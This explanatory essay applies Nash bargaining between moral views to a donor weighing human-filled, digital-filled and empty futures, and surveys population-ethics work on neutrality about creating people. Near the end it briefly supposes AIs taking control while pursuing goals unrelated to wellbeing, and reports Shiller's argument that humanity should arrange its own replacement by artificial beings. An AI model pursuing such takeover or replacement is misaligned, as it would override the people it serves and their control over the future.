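# How moral views that are indifferent to whether a future exists behave in bargaining under moral uncertainty

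## How can moral views bargain with one another?

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral view is correct. Someone can know exactly how farmers treat pigs and still wonder whether eating pork is wrong. According to Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, philosophers gave the problem little attention until the end of the twentieth century, apart from a burst of interest among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. One answer philosophers have since developed treats a person's rival moral views as parties to a negotiation, so that the appropriate thing to do is whatever the parties would agree on.

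Suppose Ines is writing a will that leaves her fortune to projects that shape the distant future, but she can't decide which of two moral views is right. On the total view, a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains, no matter whose it is. On the rival view, it is neither good nor bad that a future exists, and all that matters is who lives in it. When Ines takes this view, she wants those people to be humans rather than conscious machines. She can assign each view a credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly she believes it. For example, she might give 0.6 to the total view and 0.4 to its rival.

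In one sense, Ines should do what the correct moral view requires, but she doesn't know which view is correct. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) assumes that "should" also has a sense that depends on her credences, much as someone unsure of the weather should pack a raincoat even if the day turns out dry. Some philosophers deny that there is such a sense. If they are right, there is no point in asking how her views ought to bargain.

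### Two standard answers, and a parliament

The most popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it on a given moral view, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across views, weighted by credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of Jane, a donor with 60% credence in a view on which a dollar for deworming children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view on which the reverse is true. A deworming dollar scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and a soup-kitchen dollar scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, so the method requires Jane to give every dollar to deworming. Adding scores across views only makes sense if a unit on one view equals a unit on the other. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why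 Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the method for cases where the views share a scale, but philosophers still dispute how often they do.

A simpler approach is to follow only one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. This needs no common unit, but it ignores how much is at stake on each view, and it depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. That person would have to live as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9% credence.

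The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that a person should imagine a moral parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person acts on the result. Delegates for a view with little credence can still win on a question they think enormously important if they give way on others. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction.

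Newberry and Ord illustrate the idea with a diner, Kira. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% in an absolute prohibition on pork. If she followed only her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. In the parliament, delegates from the other three views unite against the pie, the all-animals delegates lobby against the linguine with clams, and nobody much minds the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, although many delegates would prefer another dish. In their version, the delegates negotiate believing that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the vote, so even a majority fears that a small minority might win and has a reason to make concessions.

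### A bargaining problem, step by step

A parliament's decisions depend on its rules, and the metaphor doesn't specify most of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore used bargaining theory from economics instead of voting, which makes it possible to calculate what the parties would agree on. Jane's donation is a simple example.

One begins with the options. Jane can divide her money between the two charities in any proportion, and she can also let chance decide, as a couple who disagree about the park and the cinema can toss a coin. Each delegate then assigns every option a utility, a number that reflects the delegate's attitude to gambles. If a delegate's best option counts 1 and its worst counts 0, and the delegate would as soon have some middling option for certain as a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance of the worst, then the middling option counts 0.7. In Jane's case the deworming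 delegate's utility is just the share of the money that goes to deworming, and the soup-kitchen delegate's is the share that goes to soup kitchens. (The five-to-one ratio drops out once each delegate's worst and best outcomes stand at 0 and 1.)

Some options are wasteful. If Jane burned a tenth of the money, both delegates could do better. Removing all such options leaves the Pareto frontier, the set of options from which no delegate can gain unless another loses. Every division of Jane's whole sum between deworming and soup is on the frontier, including giving everything to one of them.

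The delegates want opposite ends of the frontier, so the frontier alone doesn't determine which agreement they reach. Calculating the agreement also requires a fallback, the outcome assumed if bargaining fails, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement requires everyone's consent, whereas any one party can bring about the fallback by refusing. So no party accepts less than the fallback would give it. Theorists disagree about what the fallback should be when the parties are moral views. For now, we will assume it gives each of Jane's delegates its worst outcome, which has a value of 0.

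The last step is a rule that picks one point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that a handful of conditions leave only one candidate. The parties leave no joint gain unclaimed, and parties in identical positions gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference to the agreement, and neither does rewriting a party's utilities on a new scale. The rule that meets these conditions is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. Moral views rarely have equal credence, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version, which gives up only the condition about identical positions. With two views, the Nash solution is the option that makes

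(u₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^c₂

as large as possible. Here u is the utility a delegate gets from the option, d is the utility it would get from the fallback, and c is the credence in its view.

If a share s of Jane's money goes to deworming, the product is s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4. It peaks at about 0.51 when deworming gets 60% of the money and soup kitchens get 40%, in line with Jane's credences. At s = 0.9 it is only 0.37. If there is also a third charity to which both delegates assign a utility of 0.7, funding it alone gives a product of 0.7, so the delegates choose it over their favourites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use these same utilities to show that such a compromise beats every other option, including mixtures, for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

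The formula uses only expected utilities. If each delegate's utility rises linearly with its share of the money, a 60/40 split therefore scores the same as a lottery with a 60% chance of sending all of it to deworming. This makes a share of a prize equivalent to the same probability of getting the whole prize. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach, because they suspect that most people who like to divide their donations would not be just as happy to flip a weighted coin for the entire sum.

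### Why a delegate with little to gain is strong

Jane never had to say how a unit of good on one view compares with a unit on the other. If the soup-kitchen delegate's utilities are multiplied by ten, its gain from every option grows tenfold. The product then grows by the same factor for every option (10^0.4, or about 2.5), so the same option remains best. Adding a constant to the delegate's utilities changes nothing, because the fallback rises by the same amount. Kaczmarek and colleagues see this as a defence against fanaticism, because a delegate whose view has a tiny credence cannot take over Jane's decisions by claiming that the stakes are astronomical. The way theories are counted doesn't matter either, since ten identical versions of utilitarianism with 9% credence each have the same effect on the product as one with 90%.

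A tolerable fallback makes a delegate stronger. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party that stands to gain little from agreement has the better bargaining position, and a new calculation for Jane's case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that if the talks fail, soup kitchens get 40% of the money anyway and the rest is lost. The soup-kitchen delegate can then gain at most 0.6 from agreement, instead of 1. If s is the other delegate's share, the product becomes s^0.6 × (0.6 − s)^0.4, which peaks at s = 0.36. Soup kitchens therefore get 64% of the money, although Jane's credence in that view is only 40%.

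This happens because the product responds to proportional changes. Taking 0.1 from a party whose gain is 0.2 halves that gain, while taking 0.1 from a gain of 2 reduces it by only a twentieth. The formula therefore tends to protect small gains at the expense of large ones, which can disadvantage a delegate who has much to lose under the fallback. If the fallback again gives soup kitchens nothing, but failure to agree also wipes out an existing deworming programme worth twice Jane's budget, the deworming delegate gains a great deal from any agreement. The product is then highest when soup kitchens get all the money, even though Jane has more credence in the view that favours deworming.

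Whether a delegate has "little to gain" is measured on its own scale. Rescaling doesn't change the result, so a delegate gets no advantage from caring only mildly about the outcome. It is in a strong position when its fallback is already close to the best it could hope for.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank their bargaining method below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they call it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. One of their main worries is how to bundle decisions. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split evenly between total utilitarianism, which treats the donation as the more important decision, and common-sense morality, which gives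 more importance to the decision about killing. If the delegates representing these views bargain over each decision separately, the method yields a fair coin toss on each. If they bargain over both together, Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, so each delegate gets its way on the decision it considers more important. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that one should bundle whatever the person is able to decide on at one time. This rule seems reasonable, though they leave open exactly what counts as being able to decide.

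### Delegates in the head and delegates at the table

Bargaining between moral views is a metaphor when it happens inside one person's head, so, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the views failed to agree. The theorist has to choose a fallback that makes the method give sensible answers.

Bargaining between groups of people is literal. Nash was thinking of trade between nations and negotiations between an employer and a union, and his worked example has two men, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. If they cannot agree, each keeps what he has. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, and Bill gains 12 while Jack gains 5. Each man's utility scale is arbitrary, so these figures do not show that Bill did better. People with different moral views can also bargain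 in this way, which Ord has called moral trade. The exponents in the formula then represent each side's bargaining power, which may have little to do with how credible anyone finds its moral view.

### Two views and three futures

Ines's will involves three possible futures. In the human-filled future, humans and their descendants live on. In the digital-filled future, digital minds take their place. These are AI systems that are conscious or have moral status for some other reason. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, recent progress in machine learning suggests that such minds may become a reality in the foreseeable future. The empty future contains no morally significant beings, for example because humans went extinct and left no successors.

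The total view's delegate ranks the empty future last, provided that the lives in the other two are good on the whole. If digital minds can be more numerous or happier than humans, it ranks the digital-filled future first and the human-filled one somewhere in between. The other delegate represents the human-preferring view and ranks the human-filled future above the digital-filled one. This view can be described as existence-indifferent, though that is not an established term. It ranks futures by which beings fill them and treats the existence of a future as neither good nor bad in itself. It is much less clear where the empty future belongs in this ranking. If the empty future is also the outcome when the delegates fail to agree, its rank determines how much this delegate can gain from an agreement, and so how strong its bargaining position is.

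No published work seems to take up this exact question. Bargaining between moral views is a small field, and Kaczmarek and colleagues knew of no philosophers who had discussed it before Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. The literature does contain some similar cases. In one, from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), a donor has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a view that favours making people happy over making happy people. The first view's delegate wants to prevent human extinction, and the second's wants to relieve poverty. These projects barely affect each other, so each delegate spends its own share of the money and they have no need to bargain. Ines's delegates conflict, because digital minds cannot fill any part of the future that humans fill.

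Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a bargain between a total utilitarian and an anti-natalist, who thinks it gravely wrong to create people at all. If one delegate funds a fertility charity and the other gives the same amount to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. In the example, each delegate values malaria nets at 3 points and their favourite charity at 10, and the Nash solution gives all the money to the nets. But an anti-natalist is hostile to new lives, not indifferent to them. Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe an indifferent delegate, who represents common-sense morality and would as happily buy a car as give the money to charity. A utilitarian delegate has nothing to offer him, because he is indifferent about the only thing being bargained over, and they conclude that either use of his share is appropriate. Ines's human-preferring delegate, by contrast, cares a great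 deal about who fills the future. Working out what it would accept means applying Nash's formula to its view, which nobody seems to have done before.

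## Can a view be indifferent to whether a future exists and still rank who fills it?

Nash's formula requires a utility for every option, so Ines's human-preferring delegate has to assign one to the empty future, but it isn't obvious that it can. A short argument suggests that the delegate's view is inconsistent, and the known replies to that argument imply very different rankings for the empty future or leave it unranked. The argument and the replies come from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be.

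In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. He thinks it is the most common intuition on the subject, and he finds it attractive himself. He sees it in how people count the benefits of a safer road. Some of the people the road saves go on to have descendants, whose total wellbeing is usually far greater than that of the people saved. Yet Broome knew of no economist who had included the descendants' wellbeing when valuing road safety.

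Broome states the intuition as a claim about how good worlds are: if two worlds differ only in that one contains an extra person, neither is better than the other. Almost everyone thinks it is bad to add a life full of suffering, and some think it is good to add an extremely happy one, so the intuition applies only to lives in a wide "neutral range" of wellbeing between these extremes.

Taken at face value, neutrality has drastic implications. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, imagines that the Earth will be vaporised next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless each person now alive endures suffering slightly worse than such a death. If they endure it, a thousand more generations will exist. On an obvious reading of Narveson's slogan, people should accept annihilation, because they have strong reasons to avoid the suffering and no reason to ensure that later generations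 exist. Many people who like the slogan would balk at this.

Ines's human-preferring view extends neutrality from single lives to whole futures. It also adds a preference for humans, which doesn't come from Narveson's slogan. *Modal Ethics* (Roberts 2016), for example, develops a "narrow" version of neutrality in which any conscious being counts as a person, human or not. On that version, conscious machines, once they exist, would be among the people Narveson wants to make happy.

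### A contradiction in three lines

The most natural way for the delegate to express its indifference is to treat a filled future as exactly as good as an empty one. That leads to trouble at once:

1. A human-filled future is exactly as good as an empty one.
2. A digital-filled future is exactly as good as an empty one.
3. So a human-filled future is exactly as good as a digital-filled one.

The third line follows because "exactly as good as" works like "exactly as tall as". If two sisters are each exactly as tall as their mother, neither sister is taller than the other. So a delegate who accepts the first two lines cannot rank the human-filled future above the digital-filled one, which was the only ranking the delegate cared about.

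Broome makes the same argument about a single life. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) restates it with a numerical example. Adam has a lifetime wellbeing of 3 and Eve has 4, while Cain may or may not exist. Suppose that adding Cain at a wellbeing of 1 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and that adding him at 3 does too. Then a world with Cain at 3 is no better than a world with Cain at 1. But it is better, because Cain is better off and nobody is worse off. So at most one level of wellbeing can be exactly neutral, whereas the intuition of neutrality covers a range of levels.

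Broome considers avoiding the contradiction by treating some options as incomparable, or incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. If the two choices were equally good, a slightly safer passage to Britain would make escaping the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. If a world with Cain is incomparable with a world without him, whatever his level within the neutral range, the contradiction disappears, because one world can be better than another even if both are incomparable with a third.

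Broome's complaint about this repair is that it makes neutrality "greedy". Rabinowicz's numbers show what he means:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

World B is world A with Cain added in the neutral range, so A is not better than B. World C is better than B, since Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1, and everyone ends up equal. So A is not better than C either, because anything better than C would also be better than B. Yet C differs from A only in that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and Cain exists, which is neutral. A bad change plus a neutral one should make C worse than A, but adding Cain has cancelled Eve's loss. In other examples, adding a person cancels a gain in the same way.

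Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will be killing around 7 million people a year by 2100. Climate change will also alter how many people are ever born, probably by a large number, since each extra or missing person affects every later generation. If that change in population is greedily neutral, it may neutralize the badness of the deaths, and climate change would then be neither good nor bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition, at least as a claim about goodness.

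Ines's delegate would have the same difficulty. Suppose one project gives everyone now alive a good life but leads to an empty future, while another gives them bad lives but leads to a future filled with humans. If the delegate finds the two futures incomparable, it may be unable to judge the second project worse, however much it cares about people alive today.

### Treating the empty future as incomparable

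Rabinowicz accepts greed. He thinks Broome conflates two senses of "neutral". A change may be neutral because it leaves the value of the world unchanged, in which case combining it with a bad change must make the world worse, or because the new world is neither better nor worse than the old one. Adding Cain is neutral only in the second sense, so it can offset Eve's loss. This reply seems logically sound, but it gives up much of what made neutrality attractive, which was that people could ignore the size of future populations when they judged a policy.

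Broome's own theory has a similar problem, as Rabinowicz points out. Broome adds up how far each life lies above or below a single neutral level, but he thinks it is vague where that level lies. Suppose Adam has 30 and Eve has 40 in one world, while in another they both have 3, as do a hundred added people. If the neutral level is 1, the first world scores 29 + 39 = 68 and the second scores 102 × 2 = 204. If the neutral level is 3, they score 64 and 0. Unless Broome can say which level is correct, he can't say whether the second world is worse than the first, even though Adam and Eve are much worse off in it.

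Broome also objects that the incomparability is unexplained. Sartre's student was torn between two very different values, but a world with Cain just contains more of whatever makes people valuable. In reply, Rabinowicz defines value in terms of preference. One world is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and the two are incomparable if people may reasonably prefer either. One person might set a benchmark of 1 and welcome any new life above it, while another sets it at 3. A third might be undecided between benchmarks and have gaps in her preferences. This account describes the pattern but does not explain why more than one benchmark should be permissible. That question is especially awkward for Ines's delegate, who denies that the existence of a future has any value of its own, so it is hard to see which two values would clash.

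Rabinowicz later found another problem with his theory. In his chapter of *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2020), he compares a world of terrible lives with a world of lives that are just worth living. His theory implies that the second world, if large enough, is not better than the first, an implication he calls "worrying and highly implausible".

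Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, gives another argument that populations of different sizes are incomparable. In his view, total wellbeing still ranks populations of the same size. He thinks that happiness matters because it is good for the people who have it, and that total utilitarians usually treat people as mere containers for it. For existence to be better for Cain than non-existence, there would have to be two lives to compare, and if Cain never exists there is only one. A missing life also has no features that could make it better or worse than anything. Rabinowicz disputes the claim about Cain. He argues that if Cain exists, his life can be better for him than the state of affairs in which he doesn't, because that state of affairs is an abstract thing that we can talk about even though it never came about.

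Bader's view solves the delegate's problem, but at the same time it removes the delegate's preference for humans. It makes the empty future incomparable with the other two, and it also makes a future of ten billion humans incomparable with one of a trillion digital minds. If the two populations were the same size, the view would rank the happier one higher, whether or not it was human.

Bader also suggests an idea that would suit the delegate better, which is that a population with nobody in it might not be a population at all, just as a life with no moments in it isn't a life. Then the empty future could be left out of the ranking while all futures with people in them stayed comparable. Bader leaves open whether this is right, and even if it is, it may not apply to Ines. Broome counts Julius Caesar as part of the world's population, because he means everyone who ever lives. That population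 is still enormous if humans die out, so the delegate would have to insist on valuing the future separately from the past.

### Reasons that depend on someone existing

The first line of the argument could be true and the second false. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends an asymmetry of this kind, in which there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Frick thinks philosophers have failed to explain this because they treat wellbeing as something to promote, so that more of it always counts in favour. He argues that our reasons to give people wellbeing are instead conditional on their existence. Promises work in a similar way. Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them, so someone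 who promises nothing does no worse in that respect than someone who keeps a hundred promises.

Ines's delegate could borrow this structure with its own condition, that if anyone fills the future, it should be humans. The human-filled future meets the condition, and the empty future meets it by default, just as a person who makes no promises breaks none. Only the digital-filled future violates it. Frick doesn't discuss this application, which is much harsher than his own view. He objects to creating lives that are bad for the people who live them, whereas this delegate would prefer an empty future to one full of flourishing digital minds. It could soften its view by using the condition only to choose between filled futures, but then it would have no opinion about the empty one.

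Frick himself is not indifferent to extinction. His later article *On the survival of humanity* (2017) considers two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. A delegate who accepted either reason would not be existence-indifferent.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan attacks the asymmetry with a case about settling a distant planet. In the version in Roberts (2025), *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, many of the settlers would have good lives (+10 each) and far fewer would have bad ones (−10 each). If the bad lives count against settling the planet and the good lives count for nothing, settling it is wrong, however rare the bad lives are. Roberts, who defends the asymmetry, replies that settling the planet is permissible because it is a good gamble for each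 future person, considered individually. But she accepts that the settled world is worse than the one where those people never exist. Any realistic human future will also contain some bad lives, so if the delegate agrees with her, it should rank such a future below an empty one rather than be indifferent between them.

### Rankings that change with the options

Roberts calls her position "restricted neutrality": adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, provided that no available outcome is better still for any of them. If the only options are a world without Cain and a world with Cain at 1, the two are equally good. If a world with Cain at 3 is also available, the world with Cain at 1 is worse than the other two, which are equally good. There is no contradiction, because no single set of options makes both of Cain's possible lives exactly neutral. Roberts thinks Broome's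 argument makes some restriction like this essential, although she suggests a less stringent one might do.

She supports the restriction with the principle that someone's loss counts against a world only if that person exists in it. Cain at 1 has missed out on something he could have had, and that counts against the world he lives in. If he never exists, he misses out on even more, but his loss has no moral significance. McMahan believes that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and Roberts argues that he can't establish this without refuting her distinction. She claims only that his arguments don't refute it, not that she has proved it.

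Restricted neutrality doesn't favour humans either. Digital minds lose nothing if a human-filled future doesn't come about, since they wouldn't exist in it. If everyone in each filled future is as well off as they could be, Roberts's principle makes all three of Ines's futures equally good. To favour humans, the delegate would need an extra clause, which might hold that a digital-filled future is worse than an empty one if a human-filled one is available, and as good as an empty one if it isn't.

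This is consistent but strange. Suppose astronomers discover that humans can't survive the next century, whatever anyone does. The delegate learns nothing new about the digital-filled future or the empty one, yet it stops thinking that the first is worse than the second. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle many philosophers accept, which says that how two outcomes compare can't depend on whether a third is available. Roberts has to reject this principle, and Frick also rejects a version of it.

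Thomas sketches two more theories, Complex Necessitarianism and Regret Minimization, which he thinks allow neutrality in relatively plausible ways. Regret usually depends on what one could have had instead, so a ranking based on it will tend to change with the options too. Thomas warns that neutrality is hard to limit, since a theory may end up neutral about creating happy people even when doing so would benefit people who already exist, or between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

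### Giving the empty future a fixed place

Broome's conclusion was that at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral. The delegate can make a similar concession by giving the empty future a single, fixed place in its ranking. Its utility scale is arbitrary, so let the human-filled future count 1 and the digital-filled future count 0. Call the value of the empty future on this scale n. Because utilities reflect attitudes to gambles, each value of n corresponds to a pair of prospects that the delegate finds equally good:

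| n | One prospect | An equally good prospect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty future | the human-filled future |
| 0.5 | the empty future | a 50% chance of the human-filled future, otherwise the digital-filled one |
| 0 | the empty future | the digital-filled future |
| −1 | the digital-filled future | a 50% chance of the human-filled future, otherwise the empty one |

At n = 1, the delegate considers an empty future as good as a human-filled one and prefers either to a future filled with digital minds. At n = 0, it considers an empty future and a digital-filled one equally good. If n is negative, it considers an empty future worse than a digital-filled one. At n = −9, for example, it would choose a digital-filled future over a gamble between a human-filled future and an empty one, unless the chance of the human-filled future was above 90%. If n is above 1, the delegate prefers an empty future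 to a human-filled one, so its view is closer to an anti-natalist's than to Narveson's.

The reason a delegate prefers humans to digital minds also depends on n. At n = 0, the delegate values a human future and considers digital minds no worse than nobody. At n = 1, the delegate objects to digital minds replacing humans but sees no gain in a human future as such. At values in between, the delegate holds both attitudes to some degree.

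No fixed value of n makes the delegate neutral about both kinds of future. At n = 1 it counts a digital-filled future as a loss, and at n = 0 it counts a human-filled one as a gain. The delegate can still say that existence has no value of its own and that everything depends on who exists, but this is weaker than its original indifference. Broome suggests that part of the original intuition might survive as a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by remaining childless. This claim may be true, but it doesn't assign a utility to the empty future, so a bargaining model can't use it directly.

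The average view, on which a population is better the higher its average wellbeing, is a poor match for the delegate's view, although it might seem to avoid the need to choose n. It is indifferent to numbers, since a thousand people at 5 are as good as a billion at 5, and it seems to leave the empty future out of the ranking, since an empty population has no average. But it favours whoever is happier rather than favouring humans, and it is not neutral about adding people. As Bader notes, adding a life worth living can make things worse by lowering the average, and adding a miserable life can make things better by raising it.

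The average view must also specify whether past people count. If it counts everyone who ever lives, the empty future does have a value, and the delegate's attitude to extinction depends on how happy people were in the past, even as far back as ancient Egypt. Suppose that past people had an average wellbeing of 4, that either filled future will contain as many beings as have lived so far, and that humans would average 6 and digital minds 2. The all-time average is then 5 with the human-filled future, 3 with the digital-filled one and 4 with the empty one, so n = 0.5. If past people had averaged 8, the figures would be 7, 5 and 8, and n would be 1.5.

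### What the other replies give a bargaining model

A delegate with a fixed n can use Nash's formula immediately. If failed talks would leave the future empty, a delegate with a higher n has less to fear from failure. The conditional reading borrowed from Frick gives n = 1, because the human-filled and empty futures both satisfy the condition. If the delegate also accepts Roberts's ranking of the distant planet, n rises above 1 for any human-filled future with enough misery to matter, and on the strict version any misery is enough.

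If the ranking changes with the options, n does too. With all three futures available, the clause about digital minds gives n = 1. Without the human-filled future, the scale has no top and n is undefined. Nash's condition about removing unchosen options is reasonable when utilities stay fixed, but here removing an option can change the utilities. Ines would have to settle which futures are available before the delegates start bargaining, and start again if the list changed.

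Incomparability gives a range of values for n. Rabinowicz allows people to use different benchmarks, and Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prove in *The structure of critical sets* that their formal account of such ranges is equivalent to his. For Ines's delegate, every permissible preference would put the human-filled future at 1 and the digital-filled one at 0, but the value of the empty one would vary. If that value ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8, every permissible preference would rank the human-filled future above the empty one and the digital-filled one below it, so no incomparability would remain. To keep the empty future incomparable with both, the range must include at least one value of 1 or more and at least one of 0 or less. A delegate that stays fully indifferent therefore leaves its bargaining position almost completely unspecified.

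There may not even be a range. Rabinowicz permits preferences with gaps, and on Bader's view the gaps are part of how value works. Risk adds to the problem, because hardly any choice makes extinction certain, and Thomas finds neutrality especially hard to understand when an action only changes the probability of extinction. Suppose Ines asks her delegate what chance of a human-filled future, with a digital-filled one otherwise, would be exactly as good as an empty future. If the delegate has no answer, it has no value for n, so Ines can't apply Nash's formula, and the delegate may have no basis for accepting or refusing an offer.

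## Who prefers a human future, who prefers a digital one, and why?

Ines's delegates are simplified, and few published views match either of them exactly. Most people who argue about whether humans or AIs should inherit the future also think it matters that a future exists, so they aren't existence-indifferent. This is easy to miss because people can dread human extinction for different reasons.

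Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct, which might involve billions of painful deaths, from the state of being extinct afterwards. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process, while on further-loss views the state is bad too, because of everything that will never happen. An existence-indifferent person can therefore work hard to prevent a catastrophe. Her indifference would show in how she judged an extinction that hurt nobody, for example if everyone freely decided to have no children. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, sees nothing bad in that, whereas the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

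People also disagree about what "human" means. As Torres points out, Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On these definitions, a future filled with digital beings doesn't involve human extinction, so two people may agree that we should avoid human extinction even though one of them is working to replace *Homo sapiens*.

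### Keeping the future human

The best argument for preserving the human species is that people value particular things, not just the total amount of value. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Someone who values human friendships, songs and jokes has a reason to want humans to continue, even if other beings would be happier. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom mention another version, that it may be permissible for a species to favour its own members, much as states are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners.

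Shulman and Bostrom are wary of arguments for favouring humans, because people have used similar claims to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Anyone who favours humans should therefore ask how the position differs from a doctrine of racial supremacy. Loyalty to one's community might not even favour humans, since a person may be closer to a digital mind who works as their assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world. The warning counts against the claim that digital minds matter less than humans, but it counts less against Scheffler's point, because someone can want Welsh to survive without thinking that Welsh speakers matter more than anyone else.

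People who want to preserve the species usually care that a future exists, provided it is a human one. They count an empty future as a loss, so their n is below 1 on the scale from the previous section. How far below depends on what they want to keep. If they want to keep human families and human bodies, an empty future and a digital one are equally bad in this respect, and n is about 0. If they want to keep science, music and friendship, digital minds might carry some of that on, which would make the empty future the worst of the three and n negative.

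Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future, describes a related position in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he calls a "humanity forever" view. On this view, great futures are recognisably human in their values, and a future with AI successors in charge might seem to lack what people now care about, even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing offensive. The view is mainly about values, so its holders might accept digital minds who shared ours. They want those values to guide a future, which cannot happen if nobody exists to hold them.

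Some people prefer a human future simply because they doubt that AIs can be conscious or matter morally in any other way. If they are right, a future with only AIs contains no morally significant beings. Their preference for humans over AIs is then a preference that such beings exist, which is close to the opposite of existence-indifference.

### Favouring whoever would live best

The usual utilitarian case for preventing extinction rests on how many people could live later. Torres cites an estimate that the universe could support at least 10^58 digital people. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might prevent all those lives, but AIs that replaced humanity might create them. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that Bostrom's former Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat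 to humans in particular. A total utilitarian who is impartial between species has no clear reason to worry about hx-risk for the sake of the distant future, unless humans would produce more wellbeing than their successors.

Humans might create more wellbeing than AIs would. AIs that took control might be unconscious, or might pursue goals unrelated to anyone's wellbeing, while a human future would include at least some people who want to create happy lives for their own sake. But few people have that aim. Humans breed animals mostly to eat them, and many would rather leave land wild than fill it with happy beings. AIs trained on human writing might also absorb some human values. Nobody has good evidence about how large these opposing considerations are, so the total view's delegate can't choose between the two filled futures on the basis of impartiality alone, though it still ranks the empty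 future last.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can replace it. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires. He adds the principle that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. Since land, energy and effort are limited, using them for artificial beings would do more good than using them for humans. Nobody would be killed or forced to stay childless. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would live alongside its artificial descendants.

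The principle is the part of the argument most open to question. Shiller derives it from a weaker principle, that we shouldn't impose great burdens on future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice determines who they are. Almost any policy changes who will be born, so we can rarely make particular future people worse off than they would have been. He concludes that a duty not to harm the future must be a duty not to choose less wellbeing over more, and that this requires us to choose the happier population. A critic could answer that causing climate change is wrong because people will go hungry or lose their homes, whereas a human with a good life suffers no comparable hardship merely because a happier machine could have existed instead.

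Shiller also argues that if imperfections make lives better, designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them. He thinks starting afresh is probably easier than using technology to perfect humans, whose bodies weren't built for repairs. To the objection that humans add valuable diversity, he replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are. If the human species has value of its own, he thinks a token population in small communities would preserve it.

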